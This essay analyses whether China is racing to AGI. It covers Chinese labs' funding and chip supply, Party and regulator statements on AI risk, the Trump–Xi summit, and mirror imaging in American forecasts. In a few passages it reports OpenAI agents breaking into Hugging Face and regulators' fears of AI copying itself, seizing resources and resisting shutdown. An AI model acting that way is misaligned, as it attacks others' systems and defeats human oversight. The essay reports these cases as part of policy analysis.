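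Z.ai's fundraising shows how easily a budget for several purposes can be reported as a budget for self-improvement. Caixin's *智谱融资393亿港元 7月以来第二次募资* (2026) describes the sale of new shares and convertible bonds, the company's second fundraising since July. ifeng reported that 60% of the money was aimed at recursive self-improvement. Wallstreetcn's breakdown assigns that 60% to the next GLM model, self-training, and computing infrastructure for both training and everyday use, without giving a separate share for self-improvement.

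Liang's own investment is better evidence. He provided about 20 billion yuan ($3 billion), or 40%, of the 50 billion yuan DeepSeek raised in its first round. This looks like a costly signal, an action too expensive to take for show, although it may not have felt like much of a sacrifice because it also kept him in control of a company whose rising value more than doubled his fortune, to $36 billion. The revenue he turns down may be stronger evidence. According to the minutes, DeepSeek considered closing its consumer products in 2025 because it was putting so little effort into them, and it left many existing products unimproved so that its researchers could concentrate on AGI.

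### Too little interest or too few chips

Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia is one of the largest AI data centres in China. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, published by the research group Epoch AI in November 2026, estimates that it has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. ChinaTalk's Skeptic attributed China's small clusters to a lack of belief in AGI, while the Believer attributed them to a lack of chips. Either explanation would account for small clusters, so their size doesn't show which is right.

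Epoch's explanation supports the second. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best ones are less energy-efficient. This explains the limit on a site built with Huawei chips, but not why, as the Skeptic observed, China scattered the roughly one million AI chips it added in 2024.

Liang attributes the scattering of chips to China having far too many companies building foundation models. He told investors that these companies are all doing the same thing, whereas in America only about three do it. He calls this wasteful and expects three or four serious Chinese competitors to remain in the end. If he is right, the chips were scattered because many firms wanted to build leading models and no firm or government had stopped the others. This is good evidence that nobody was directing a national AGI project, but it is very little evidence of how much each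 firm wanted AGI.

Chinese companies can pool chips when they have a reason to. The Skeptic said in 2025 that nobody in China was building clusters of 100,000 chips. Tang now says that Z.ai serves its models from a cluster of more than 100,000 Chinese accelerators. These are weaker than Nvidia's best, and he complains of tight memory, missing software and documentation so poor that his engineers had to guess. But the cluster is for inference, which means running finished models. Training a new model on a cluster that size would be much stronger evidence of an interest in AGI.

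Z.ai may have had little choice. *腾讯称资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值，已通过国内供应链增加算力* (郑, 2026) reports that on the same November call, Lau said Chinese chips are entirely adequate for inference, but limits on advanced chips hurt training, so Tencent's next model may take longer. Lau had an incentive to blame a late model on the US government. Still, executives don't usually volunteer delays to investors, and the delay suggests that Tencent wants to do more than put existing models into WeChat.

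Firms' behaviour when supply improves is another clue. In September Z.ai told investors that good computing power was available on fairly favourable terms, and it raised money to buy and rent more, even though it still had about HK$20 billion unspent from July. By November, after new restrictions, Lau said that advanced computing power had become scarcer for all Chinese companies, even overseas. Companies whose buying rises and falls with supply are probably short of chips. It is harder to tell what they need the chips for, since growing demand from customers would produce the same rush to buy.

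It may be more useful to look at how labs use resources that export controls don't restrict. A lab that wanted AGI but lacked chips would probably put its best people on research that needs few of them. DeepSeek does this. Liang says exploratory research uses very little computing power, and ChinaTalk reports that his researchers spend at least half their time on projects they choose themselves. About half of his core researchers are labelling training data, which he considers the bottleneck at this stage. A lab with little interest in AGI would move those people to products. On this evidence, DeepSeek wants to build AGI but is short of chips. Tencent is harder to place because it is spending heavily on both products and new models.

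Beijing's limits on imports of Nvidia's H200 chips are evidence about officials rather than the labs, which might well have bought more. Chan argues that a government racing to AGI would have let the chips in. This is a strong argument against a race in which a year's delay could be decisive, but a weaker one against the view that Beijing wants AGI in the long run, because DeepSeek makes a similar choice on a smaller scale. According to the minutes, Liang buys Huawei chips mainly to support the Chinese hardware industry, since DeepSeek can "acquire some noncompliant chips", presumably ones that American rules forbid. If someone who puts AGI above everything else is willing to help pay for Huawei's development, a government that does the same may want AGI too.

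Huawei's allocation of its chips is evidence against a state-directed race to AGI. Huawei apparently allotted 16,000 of its Ascend 950 chips to DeepSeek and more to bigger internet companies. Liang thought those companies needed them more, and they may also be larger customers. But if the government had been steering scarce chips towards AGI, DeepSeek would have been the obvious recipient.

### Chorzempa and Chan on the companies

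Martin Chorzempa thinks Chinese firms take AGI more seriously than most people believe. He told Thompson that DeepSeek's stated goal is AGI, that Moonshot's is AGI and globalisation, and that other labs talk on earnings calls about unleashing recursive self-improvement. He also describes the labs as "fast followers" that expect the Americans to solve the hard problems of alignment and security first, and hope to copy the solutions. Such followers would keep working towards AGI but would have no reason to spend money on getting there first.

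Kyle Chan argues in the Brookings commentary that Chinese developers are competing mainly on efficiency, adoption and "physical integration", meaning AI built into robots, cars and devices. He gives an example of each. Alibaba has cut the memory its models need by storing their numbers less precisely. Developers around the world download Chinese models because they are free. ByteDance and the phone maker ZTE have launched a smartphone whose assistant can operate apps by itself. Chan attributes this pattern partly to policy and partly to shortages of chips and money.

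Chorzempa relies mostly on what companies say, and Chan on what they release. Both kinds of evidence are biased. Founders have reasons to exaggerate to investors, as Zhu Songchun complained. Products are easier to see than research, so even if a lab spent most of its effort on AGI, outsiders would mainly see its cheap models and its chatbot.

Chan and Chorzempa are also partly talking about different companies, so they could both be right. Chan's evidence on cars, robotaxis and humanoid robots comes largely from firms such as BYD, WeRide and Unitree, while Chorzempa describes the labs that build frontier models.

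Chan's evidence on adoption and robotics is strong, but the focus on efficiency doesn't support his case, because a lab that wanted AGI and had few chips would work hard on efficiency too. Two of his main examples come from DeepSeek and Moonshot, which both say AGI is their goal. His remark that Liang and Wu are exceptions in talking about AGI also looks dated after AGI-Next and Tang's memo. Chorzempa's view now fits the leading labs better than Chan's does, though Chan's is the better fit for the rest of the industry, which is much larger.

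### When a lab's aim becomes the state's

None of this makes AGI an aim of the Chinese state. Liang, the country's most committed believer in AGI, met both Premier Li Qiang and Xi Jinping after DeepSeek's success in early 2025. The Skeptic noted that the government work report Liang had discussed with Li then promoted AI+, the wide application of large models, and AI-equipped phones and computers. So officials celebrated Liang but carried on with applications.

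Liang told investors in 2026 that DeepSeek had to earn money because "the government won't give me a single cent." ChinaTalk advises against taking this literally. He was probably reassuring them that he would manage their money carefully, and Fan and Li list a state fund, the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, among DeepSeek's backers. Z.ai's investors also include state-led funds. A state fund may buy into a successful AI company for the return, or to strengthen Chinese industry, without sharing the founder's goal. Liang and Beijing clearly agree on making China independent of foreign chips, but that would suit even a government interested only in applications.

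Some kinds of state support would be harder to explain that way. Officials could pay for huge training runs with no prospect of profit, order Huawei to serve DeepSeek before Tencent, or merge competing labs instead of letting the market thin them out, as Liang expects it to. ChinaTalk ended its 2025 debate by saying to watch for a radical centralisation of resources together with a change in public tone. Investors have since put far more money into the leading labs, but the money is split among rivals, and the state's investment has not united them in a single project.

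Beijing could also decide late to pursue AGI. It has not needed to make AGI a goal while companies pursue it with mostly private money, and the Party has enough power over those companies to take control of one that came close to building it.

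## Control and stability in Chinese leaders' statements on AI

The Party's power over Chinese AI companies also underlies an argument that Beijing won't gamble on AGI. Many China specialists hold that the Party puts its own rule above everything else and that AGI would be hard to control politically. On this view, China's leaders would choose weaker AI so that they could govern it. Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, writes that the Party worries mostly about how AI could affect its control of the political process.

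The argument assumes that the Party sees coming second as less dangerous than building an AGI it might not control, though people often leave this premise out. If an American AGI looked like the greater threat to Party rule, the same concern for survival would be a reason to hurry.

It also matters what exactly officials are afraid of, because their warnings about AI mix at least three worries.

| Worry | Example | Obvious response |
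|---|---|---|
| Social unrest | deepfakes or chatbots spread rumours and criticism of the Party | censor and license what the public uses |
| Foreign influence | another country uses AI for propaganda, spying or sabotage | build Chinese models, chips and defences |
| Loss of human control | an AI system pursues goals of its own and resists being stopped | test and limit the most capable systems, including those the public never sees |

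Only the fear of losing human control gives a government a direct reason to hold back from AGI, since fear of foreign influence may well encourage it to pursue AGI.

### Approving chatbots before release

China's interim measures on generative AI took effect in August 2023. A company that wants to offer the public a chatbot capable of influencing opinion must assess the chatbot's security and register it with the Cyberspace Administration. Officials can hold a product back until they are satisfied, so the registration works much like a licence. The measures forbid content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system. A 2024 technical standard required a model to refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it shouldn't answer and no more than 5% of a set it should answer, which included some on China's political system and history.

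The rules delayed at least one important product. Baidu unveiled its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but opened it to the public only at the end of August, after regulators approved it. Five months was a long time in the year after ChatGPT appeared, and a government that cared above all about catching up could have waived the approval requirement.

But the delay affected the release of a product. The measures exempt organisations that develop AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a lab could train a far more capable model and use it for its own research without registering anything. Licensing may slow research indirectly, since a company with a delayed product has less money to spend, but it mostly changes which topics Chinese chatbots will discuss. It has not kept many companies out, as regulators had registered 346 services by March 2025.

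### Ding's remark and Xi's horse

Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025 that China would not engage in unrestrained international competition over AI. Taken literally, this rules out a race, though "unrestrained" leaves room for a great deal of competition. Ding was also speaking to foreign politicians and executives, to whom China wanted to appear responsible. Three months later, Xi told the Politburo that China must win an advantage in AI.

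Ding also compared safety to the brakes of a car, without which the driver can't accelerate with confidence. He was treating safety as a condition for going fast rather than a reason to go slowly.

At the World AI Conference in July 2026, Xi similarly compared AI to a *qianlima* (千里马), a legendary horse that can cover a thousand *li* in a day, and said it should run both fast and steadily. Two days later, a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website said that stability without speed is stagnation and that speed without stability is reckless. It named biased algorithms, information bubbles and misuse of data as the risks. In August, People's Daily wrote that safety and development had never been an either-or choice.

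These slogans fit poorly with the argument from political control, which assumes that leaders see a trade-off and choose control, because official media deny that the trade-off exists. In practice officials do have to choose, as they did with Ernie Bot, and their choices are much better evidence of their priorities than the slogans are.

### Chen Yixin on AI and Party rule

The most discussed statement of the Party's political fears is an essay that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published on September 13, 2026 in an outlet of the Cyberspace Administration. According to Rao's *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (2026), Chen named six main risks, including one to the security of China's political regime. The News International's *China’s spy chief reveals growing fears over AI’s impact on communist party* (2026) presented the essay as a warning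 of an immediate risk to the Party's hold on power.

According to Catherine Thorbecke's *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026), Chen's first concern was that deepfakes, influence operations and "cognitive warfare" could ruin social stability. The second was cyberthreats that would make it easier to collect sensitive and personal information. Human extinction doesn't come up. Thorbecke contrasts this with the alarm in Silicon Valley, where Amodei had published his call for slower development a day earlier. Chen was probably not replying to Amodei, though, since an official essay normally takes more than a day to write and clear.

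Chen's first concern covers both social unrest and foreign influence, because either a bored teenager or a foreign intelligence service could make a destabilising deepfake. Combining the two is typical of his ministry. In April he had published an article in *Qiushi* listing six threats to China, and Trivium China's (2026) summary puts foreign-backed subversion first.

The April list also included great-power competition over technology. Chen wrote that the use of AI in the conflict between the United States, Israel and Iran, for instance to recognise targets, showed its "tremendous impact" on future warfare. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), his September essay warned that advanced American models, such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, could endanger China's critical information infrastructure. A minister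 who believes these things has good reason to want powerful Chinese AI, so the essay that specialists can cite as evidence that the Party fears AI is also evidence that it fears falling behind.

Chen's job is to find threats to the regime, and an industry minister would surely have written a different list. The essay shows that political worries about AI have a powerful advocate in Beijing, but not that he wins when those worries conflict with economic growth.

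### The *Qiushi* article on an "intelligence explosion"

Chinese regulators had been writing about loss of human control over AI for two years before the Party's theory journal took it up in November 2026. In September 2024, a safety framework overseen by the Cyberspace Administration did not rule out future AI acquiring resources, copying itself and competing with humans for control. The September 2025 version added that this might follow a sudden, unexpectedly large "leap" in intelligence. An expert commentary on the regulator's website then said the aim was to guard against threats to human survival.

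The Party's theory journals were slower to adopt this view. In June 2026 a scholar writing in *Hongqi Wengao*, a sister journal of *Qiushi*, described panic about machines replacing people as a misunderstanding that could lead to strategic misjudgement. In July an article in *Qiushi* itself expressed concern that people would surrender their judgement to algorithms, but insisted that AI was a tool. Both articles said, in almost the same words, that however large computing clusters become, AI remains in essence an extension of human intelligence. This may have been the accepted formula, or one writer may have copied the other.

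Chinese media could discuss loss of control openly. After OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face that same month, Zhong Yan described the incident on *Qiushi*'s website, explained how a capable system might do harm while single-mindedly pursuing a goal, and concluded that more and more people saw loss of control as a "real" risk. The scientist Zeng Yi had already said at a forum in Beijing that AI might cause human extinction, and the news site Guancha (观察者网) put his words in a headline.

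According to a summary by jacquesthibs, *Qiushi* warned on November 16 that in an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发, *zhineng baofa*), AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival.

Translators disagree about the term. "Intelligence explosion" is the English name for runaway recursive self-improvement, and its closest Chinese equivalent is 智能爆炸 (*zhineng baozha*), where *baozha* is the word for a bomb exploding. *Baofa* is broader and can describe a volcano erupting, an epidemic or war breaking out, or a fashionable industry booming. The June article in *Hongqi Wengao* used it for the boom in deep learning, where it clearly did not refer to self-improving machines. Some Chinese readers therefore prefer the translation "intelligence burst".

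The choice of translation affects how *Qiushi* seems to expect AI to become dangerous. "Explosion" suggests that *Qiushi* has accepted the American theory of recursive self-improvement, while "burst" implies only a rapid increase in ability, much like the "leap" in the 2025 framework. Either translation keeps the warning about human survival, which matters more for judging what the Party fears.

Matt Sheehan calls it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. The regulator's website had mentioned human survival a year earlier, but a theory journal that Party officials read across the country gives the idea much more standing.

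Even so, the article may not signal a change of policy. Some readers take it as the journal's own view, and *Qiushi* had published quite different views of AI months earlier. The article does not call for a slowdown. A Politburo readout or State Council document using the same language would be far better evidence of a policy change.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Three days after the article appeared, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, where China was hosting the APEC (Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation) summit. The American account of their discussion of AI is more detailed and more ambitious than the Chinese one.

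Trump said the next day that the two leaders had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that he and Xi, both strongly interested in superintelligence, had discussed it without going into what it meant. *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the two had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that he called this one of the trip's major achievements. Xi and President Biden had made a narrower agreement in 2024, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

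In Xinhua's account, Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more, guard against AI safety risks, and ensure that AI always remains under human control. This comes at the end of his remarks, after Taiwan, trade, drugs, migrants and telephone fraud. The account mentions neither guardrails nor military AI, and the only agreement it reports is to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole.

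The two accounts are compatible, because Chinese readouts are selective and Xi's sentence about human control is broad enough to include weapons. But the omission means Beijing has not publicly committed to what Bessent described. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

Xinhua also reports that Trump wanted more cooperation in agriculture, energy and 超级智能 ("superintelligence"). Faisal (2026) explains in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* that "SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's preferred term for advanced AI in general. Xinhua apparently translated the American label literally, so its use of the term doesn't necessarily mean that the leaders discussed machines far beyond human ability. In the same Xinhua account, Xi speaks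 only of 人工智能 ("artificial intelligence").

The meeting is weak evidence about racing. Both leaders could endorse human control without giving up anything, and neither agreed to train smaller models or to let the other side inspect its labs. Shortly before the meeting, Washington had tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China. Bessent said the military understanding had nothing to do with the two countries' competition.

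### From fear to restraint

Some evidence supports the inference that Beijing won't race on AI because it fears losing control. The Party has accepted large economic losses to keep control of technology companies. In November 2020, two days before trading was due to begin, regulators stopped the payments company Ant Group from completing what would have been the world's largest share sale. China's leaders also kept Baidu's chatbot from the public for months. Given these decisions, they would probably not give a private AI lab unlimited resources without supervising it.

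But fear doesn't reliably produce restraint. Amodei thinks advanced AI could escape human control, and Anthropic builds some of the most capable models in the world. It reasons that dangerous technology is safer in careful hands, an argument the Party would find easy to adopt because it considers itself more responsible than American companies. Official commentary already makes this comparison. Zhong Yan blamed the Hugging Face attack on America's market-driven approach and neglect of safety, and faulted Europe for regulating so strictly that it hinders innovation. He wrote that China's answer was to keep developing AI while speeding up governance.

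The warnings also undermine another argument against a race, that China's leaders don't take AGI seriously. Anyone who warns that a technology might end human survival must think it could become very powerful. If Xi now shares the view in *Qiushi*, one possible reason for his past calm about the American labs no longer applies. He might then want an agreement with Washington, or want China to reach AGI first, and the article is consistent with either.

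Chinese regulators' handling of frontier research would be more informative. Under guidelines from May 2026, developers of AI agents must get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour, and users should keep the final decision over what an agent does. These rules address loss of control more directly than chatbot licensing does, but they cover agents in use rather than frontier research. China has not proposed independent monitors inside AI companies, which Anthropic advocates, and its standards allow but do not require outside safety assessments. If Beijing made labs seek permission before a very large training run, or before using a model to build its successor, it would be giving up far more capability for the sake of control than it does by delaying a chatbot over what the chatbot might say about the Party.

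## How technologists infer Chinese intentions, and mirror imaging

Many technologists who expect China to race don't start from Chinese plans, speeches or budgets. They start from what is at stake, and their argument goes roughly like this:

- AGI would give its first owner decisive power over everyone else.
- China's leaders know this, or soon will.
- States pursue decisive power.
- So China is racing to AGI, or soon will be.

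Part of this argument's appeal is that people can make it without reading Chinese. Governments hide their plans, so a way to predict those plans without relying on what governments say would be very useful. But the phrase "or soon will be" makes the conclusion hard to refute, because another year without supporting evidence from Beijing is always consistent with it.

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set out the assumptions behind the view that America should race. One is that another country is racing or is likely to, which the argument from stakes supports without any evidence from China. The decisive power they have in mind is a "decisive strategic advantage", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead big enough for complete world domination. Without such an advantage, they point out, an AI race would have no finish line and the losers could catch up later.

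A June 2025 column in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* series gave a popular version of the argument, the "theory of the case" for beating China to superhuman intelligence. According to this theory, America's economic and military dominance would disappear if China gained a decisive advantage in AI. The column credited China with talent, political will and long-term investment. But the technologies it said China was pushing were driverless cars, drones, solar power and batteries, which a government could want without any interest in AGI.

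### What Aschenbrenner, Amodei and "AI 2027" say about China

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the argument at length in *The free world must prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He acknowledges, "I genuinely do not know the intentions of the CCP" (the Chinese Communist Party). He also does not say that China was racing in 2024. He thought American companies had bet far more on AI than anyone in China had.

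Aschenbrenner predicts that China will make extraordinary efforts to compete "if and when the CCP wakes up to AGI". He expected automated software engineering, exploding AI revenue and trillion-dollar computing clusters to convince Washington of AGI's importance, and Beijing as well. His precedent is a company, Google, which looked far behind OpenAI in late 2022 but was competing seriously a year and a half later. He mentions that the Party might see AI as a threat and stifle it, but says he "wouldn't count on it".

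Aschenbrenner then proposes to "operate under the assumption" of an all-out Chinese AGI effort. It can be sensible to plan for a danger that planners can't predict, even an unlikely one, but it is a mistake to later cite the assumption as a finding. He offers evidence about the Party, including the detention of a million Uyghurs, the crushing of Hong Kong's freedoms and the threats to Taiwan. That evidence is relevant to how the Party might use superintelligence but has little to do with whether it is trying to build it.

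Dario Amodei of Anthropic makes a similar but different argument. His January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* said that if China could get millions of chips, both it and the US might have AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027, and China might then put more talent and money into military uses. Amodei didn't regard DeepSeek's staff as adversaries. They seemed to him to be curious researchers who wanted to make useful technology, but they were "beholden to an authoritarian government" that had violated human rights and behaved aggressively abroad.

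This argument is about capability and past conduct, so it could be right even if China isn't racing. A government that merely allowed its companies to build AGI could take it over afterwards. But Amodei infers what AI China would have from the chips it could get, and skips the step where someone in Beijing decides whether to buy them. Beijing's limits on H200 imports show that it doesn't always choose to buy all the chips it could.

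His later essays follow the same pattern. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes a passage from January 2026 in which he calls China the country most likely to surpass the United States in AI. The Effective Altruism Forum post *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* objects that he infers China is a threat to other countries because it is autocratic, when he should ask whether it is aggressive. This is a good objection to that passage, though the 2025 essay did mention aggression, without giving examples.

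In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his September essay calling for slower development, Amodei (2026) predicts that "CCP-associated projects" will run alignment risks that American companies are "carefully preventing", and that even if they avoid those risks they will be able to "militarily dominate democracies". Bauschard (2026) quotes the passage in *The Race to What?*, a critique from a newsletter on AI and education. The passage gives no evidence that Chinese labs would be more careless. Elsewhere in his essay, Amodei describes how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and concedes that similar, less severe incidents have happened at Anthropic.

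By November, Amodei (2026) had written in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Anthropic similarly argues, in a paper on two scenarios for 2028, that democracies must lead. These are statements about what America should do. Amodei also wants Washington to seek coordination with Beijing on AI safety while keeping its export controls, so he evidently doesn't think China's choices are fixed.

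"AI 2027", published in 2025 by the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, is a detailed scenario of how AGI might arrive. It includes a race between the United States and China. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that the scenario predicts this race but does not endorse it. A scenario can show how a race might unfold, but it can't be evidence of what Chinese leaders believe, because its writers have to choose those beliefs themselves.

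### Whether AGI would bring decisive power

Aschenbrenner uses the Gulf War to show what a technological lead can do. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but an American-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years more advanced defeated it in a 100-hour ground war. He expects superintelligence to produce a century of military progress in less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive. He doesn't think nuclear weapons would protect the country that is behind, because better sensors could find its submarines and mobile missile launchers, and swarms of tiny drones could then sabotage them.

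Matt Sheehan told Thompson that he has doubts about this, giving the example of Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's claim that a superintelligent China could demolish America's cyber and nuclear capabilities and keep the country permanently subservient. Sheehan finds that people who work on nuclear security have great difficulty accepting the idea. An attacker would have to disable almost every nuclear weapon at once, without a rehearsal, because even a few that survived could destroy its cities.

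How much a lead in AI matters depends largely on how quickly the most advanced systems improve. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper on artificial superintelligence (ASI) from the AI policy think tank IAPS, points out that there is no threshold at which a country that arrives a week earlier automatically wins. The outcome depends on the gap in capability, and if Chinese AI always stayed nearly as good as American AI, China would be unlikely to lose its place as a great power. VandeHei estimates that Chinese models are about half a year behind. That is a small gap if progress is steady, but Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of only months could be decisive during a rapid intelligence explosion.

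Bauschard adds that a better model doesn't produce drones by itself, because somebody has to find the minerals, build the factories and train the units. Aschenbrenner answers that robots would do the building. But the first robot factories would take time, and China, which already has the larger industrial base, would be building during that time too.

The Australian defence analyst Sam Roggeveen thinks whether AI is a race also depends on the kind of rivalry. Being second to get a "super weapon" would matter enormously in a struggle for survival like the Second World War. It might matter much less in a long contest for advantage like the Cold War, where it isn't clear that being second or third to get nuclear weapons made so much difference.

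These doubts are more useful for deciding what America should do than for predicting what China will do, because leaders act on what they believe. Whether Xi Jinping has a reason to race for AGI depends on whether he thinks it would bring decisive power, not on whether it actually would.

### What Chinese leaders believe, and Krejsa's question

Sheehan says Americans habitually read every development as a sign of how close AGI is, whereas "China evaluates new pieces of evidence without the conclusion in mind," as he told Thompson. He means that Americans who worry about AGI have long been drawn to that conclusion and China's political leaders have not, and he doesn't claim that the Americans are wrong. The two sides can therefore draw different lessons from the same news. An official in charge of AI+ who hears that a model has solved a famous problem may conclude only that AI is now good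 enough for the country's research institutes.

Parts of the Chinese state do take the military stakes seriously. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports on a New York Times review of more than 100 Chinese studies. The review found that military researchers fear American AI could help locate and strike China's nuclear missiles, one of the dangers Aschenbrenner described. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wrote that China and the United States both view AI as potentially decisive for future military advantage (CNAS, 2025).

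But finding missile launchers in satellite images is a single task, and an AI system could excel at it without being generally intelligent. A government that fears this can also respond more cheaply than by building AGI, for example with decoys, more launchers and quieter submarines. The studies are good evidence that Chinese officers think AI could upset the nuclear balance, but weak evidence that anyone above them thinks AGI would.

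Aschenbrenner's phrase "wakes up" suggests that China's leaders will soon believe in AGI simply by paying attention. The reaction to Amodei's September essay was less straightforward. In it he warned that AI was starting to build its own successors, and also asked Washington not to sell China powerful chips. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry took the essay as evidence that America wants "technological hegemony in AI". Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted in the Global Times that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. Chinese officials have a reason to discount a warning that AGI is near if it comes from a competitor who also wants to cut off their chips, though the ministry's private view may differ from its public one.

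Harry Krejsa said that in Xi's place he would find an American lead nearly intolerable, and he asked a useful question about these beliefs: "Why hasn't this already been more destabilizing in the US-China relationship?" Rinehart reports that the panel left the question largely unanswered. Rinehart's own answer is the applications-first reading.

If Xi was calm in 2025 because he didn't believe the labs, his calm is evidence against a race at that time, but it may not last once he does believe them. Bauschard cites a 2025 report by FP Analytics, which warned that Beijing might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort if it became convinced that American companies were close to AGI. People who take Xi's calm as proof that there is no race therefore have more reason to worry about what might change his mind.

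Disbelief is only one possible explanation. Xi might have believed the labs and wanted to catch up but lacked the chips, though that fits badly with holding back H200s. Or he might have believed them and thought that being half a year behind was safe enough. This explanation is harder to rule out, and it would make his calm much more durable.

### From wanting power to racing

Even a government that wants decisive power may not race for it. For decades after its first nuclear test in 1964, China kept an arsenal far smaller than America's, apparently satisfied with being able to retaliate. It has been expanding that arsenal quickly in recent years, so this preference was not permanent.

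China may also have easier ways to keep up. Aschenbrenner thinks security at American labs is so poor that China could steal their key algorithms, or even a finished AGI. If he is right, Beijing could let the Americans pay for the research and then steal the results. He sees theft as a way for China to enter the race, but the chance to steal is equally a reason for China not to make the sacrifices that racing requires.

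Technologists often answer that the two countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does best by racing whatever the other does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who reject this view, illustrate it with made-up scores in which only the order matters:

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **America holds back** | America 3, China 3 | America 0, China 4 |
| **America races** | America 4, China 0 | America 2, China 2 |

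China does better by racing whether America holds back (a payoff of 4 instead of 3) or races (2 instead of 0). The same is true for America, so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back.

Sheehan thinks this dynamic is real, but the table's result depends on giving both countries the same preferences. Suppose Beijing would rather be a close second than take part in an all-out race, so that China's 0 in the bottom left becomes a 3. China would still do better to race if America held back, but if America raced, China would do better to follow, as Martin Chorzempa thinks Chinese labs already do. America's payoffs are unchanged, and both countries are still pursuing their interests. Deciding which table is right requires evidence about what Beijing prefers.

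### Mirror imaging and how to test for it

Assuming that a rival shares your preferences is a form of what intelligence analysts call mirror imaging. In *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), Richards Heuer, a longtime CIA officer, wrote that analysts fill gaps in their knowledge by assuming that the other side will act as their own country would in the same circumstances. He gave reasoning that begins "if I were" some foreign official as a typical example. Heuer accepted that analysts may have to reason this way when they don't know how the other side thinks, but he considered it dangerous. In 1976, outside experts accused the CIA of mirror imaging in its Soviet estimates.

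Krejsa's question also begins with "If I were Xi Jinping", but he used the device well. He worked out what he would do in Xi's place, saw that Xi hadn't done it, and asked why. Mirror imaging goes wrong when people rely on the prediction without checking it.

Reasoning about incentives is often legitimate. To help separate it from mirror imaging, an analyst can ask whether the conclusion would change if the rival held different beliefs about AGI. Whatever China's leaders think about AGI, they will want nuclear missiles that can survive an attack and chips that Washington can't cut off, so an analyst can infer both from China's situation. But the conclusion that China will race to AGI no longer follows if its leaders think AGI is fifty years away, or that it will be as useful as electricity and no more decisive. The conclusion may still be true, but the stakes alone can't establish it, so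 the analyst needs evidence of what China's leaders believe.

Aschenbrenner's prediction fails the test, though he concedes this by writing "if and when". Amodei's case for export controls does better, because a company can build dangerous AI even if the Politburo has never believed in AGI. It is also reasonable to use American ideas to predict what DeepSeek will do, since leaked remarks by its founder, Liang Wenfeng, suggest that he shares many of them.

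Racing seems obvious to people who hold three specific beliefs, which Transformer says became popular in US policy circles after ChatGPT: that AGI was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever got there first would dominate for good. Someone who rejects any one of them has much less reason to race. These beliefs were not common sense even in America. *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023) traced the belief in coming superintelligence to "corners of Silicon Valley" and noted that it was only then gaining prominence among policymakers. If the stakes alone did not lead US policymakers to these beliefs, there is no reason to assume that Chinese policymakers have come to share them.

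American leaders don't all mean the same thing by winning the AI race. Axios reports that David Sacks, then President Trump's AI czar, told his podcast audience in 2025 that he would define it as the whole world consolidating "around the American tech stack". That goal is about market share, and a country could achieve it without AGI. A technologist who assumes Xi thinks like an American therefore also has to decide which American view of winning to attribute to him.

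Jordan Schneider, the founder of ChinaTalk, gave Thompson what he called "sort of a hot take" on where these beliefs come from. He thinks the people building AI in the West were deeply shaped by the science fiction they read when they were young about utopias after AGI, such as Iain M. Banks's novel *The Player of Games*, and now believe they are building that future. Schneider offers no evidence beyond his impression. The origin of a belief doesn't show whether it is true, but it does affect who else is likely to hold it. If technologists reached a conclusion partly through novels, a Politburo of career officials may not reach it just by reading the same test results.

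Zilan Qian thinks resources have shaped American ideas of AGI as well as Chinese ones. In a passage Thompson quotes, she writes that if each side's idea of AGI depends on what it already controls, neither is well placed to recognise what the other is building.

Chinese officials may be mirror imaging as well. Stan remarks that the commerce ministry responded to Amodei's blog as if the White House had written it. In China, the head of a leading AI company would be very unlikely to publish his own foreign policy proposals, so officials may have assumed that Amodei was speaking for Washington. Or they may have known that he wasn't and found it useful to respond as if he were.

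### The best replies

Technologists have good answers to the charge of mirror imaging. One is that incentives can override culture and lead engineers in China and San Francisco to reason the same way. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who writes kernels, the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently. Liu expects AI to match him at this within a year and mourns the skill he will lose. He carries on because other companies would build the models anyway, and concludes, "I have no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too."

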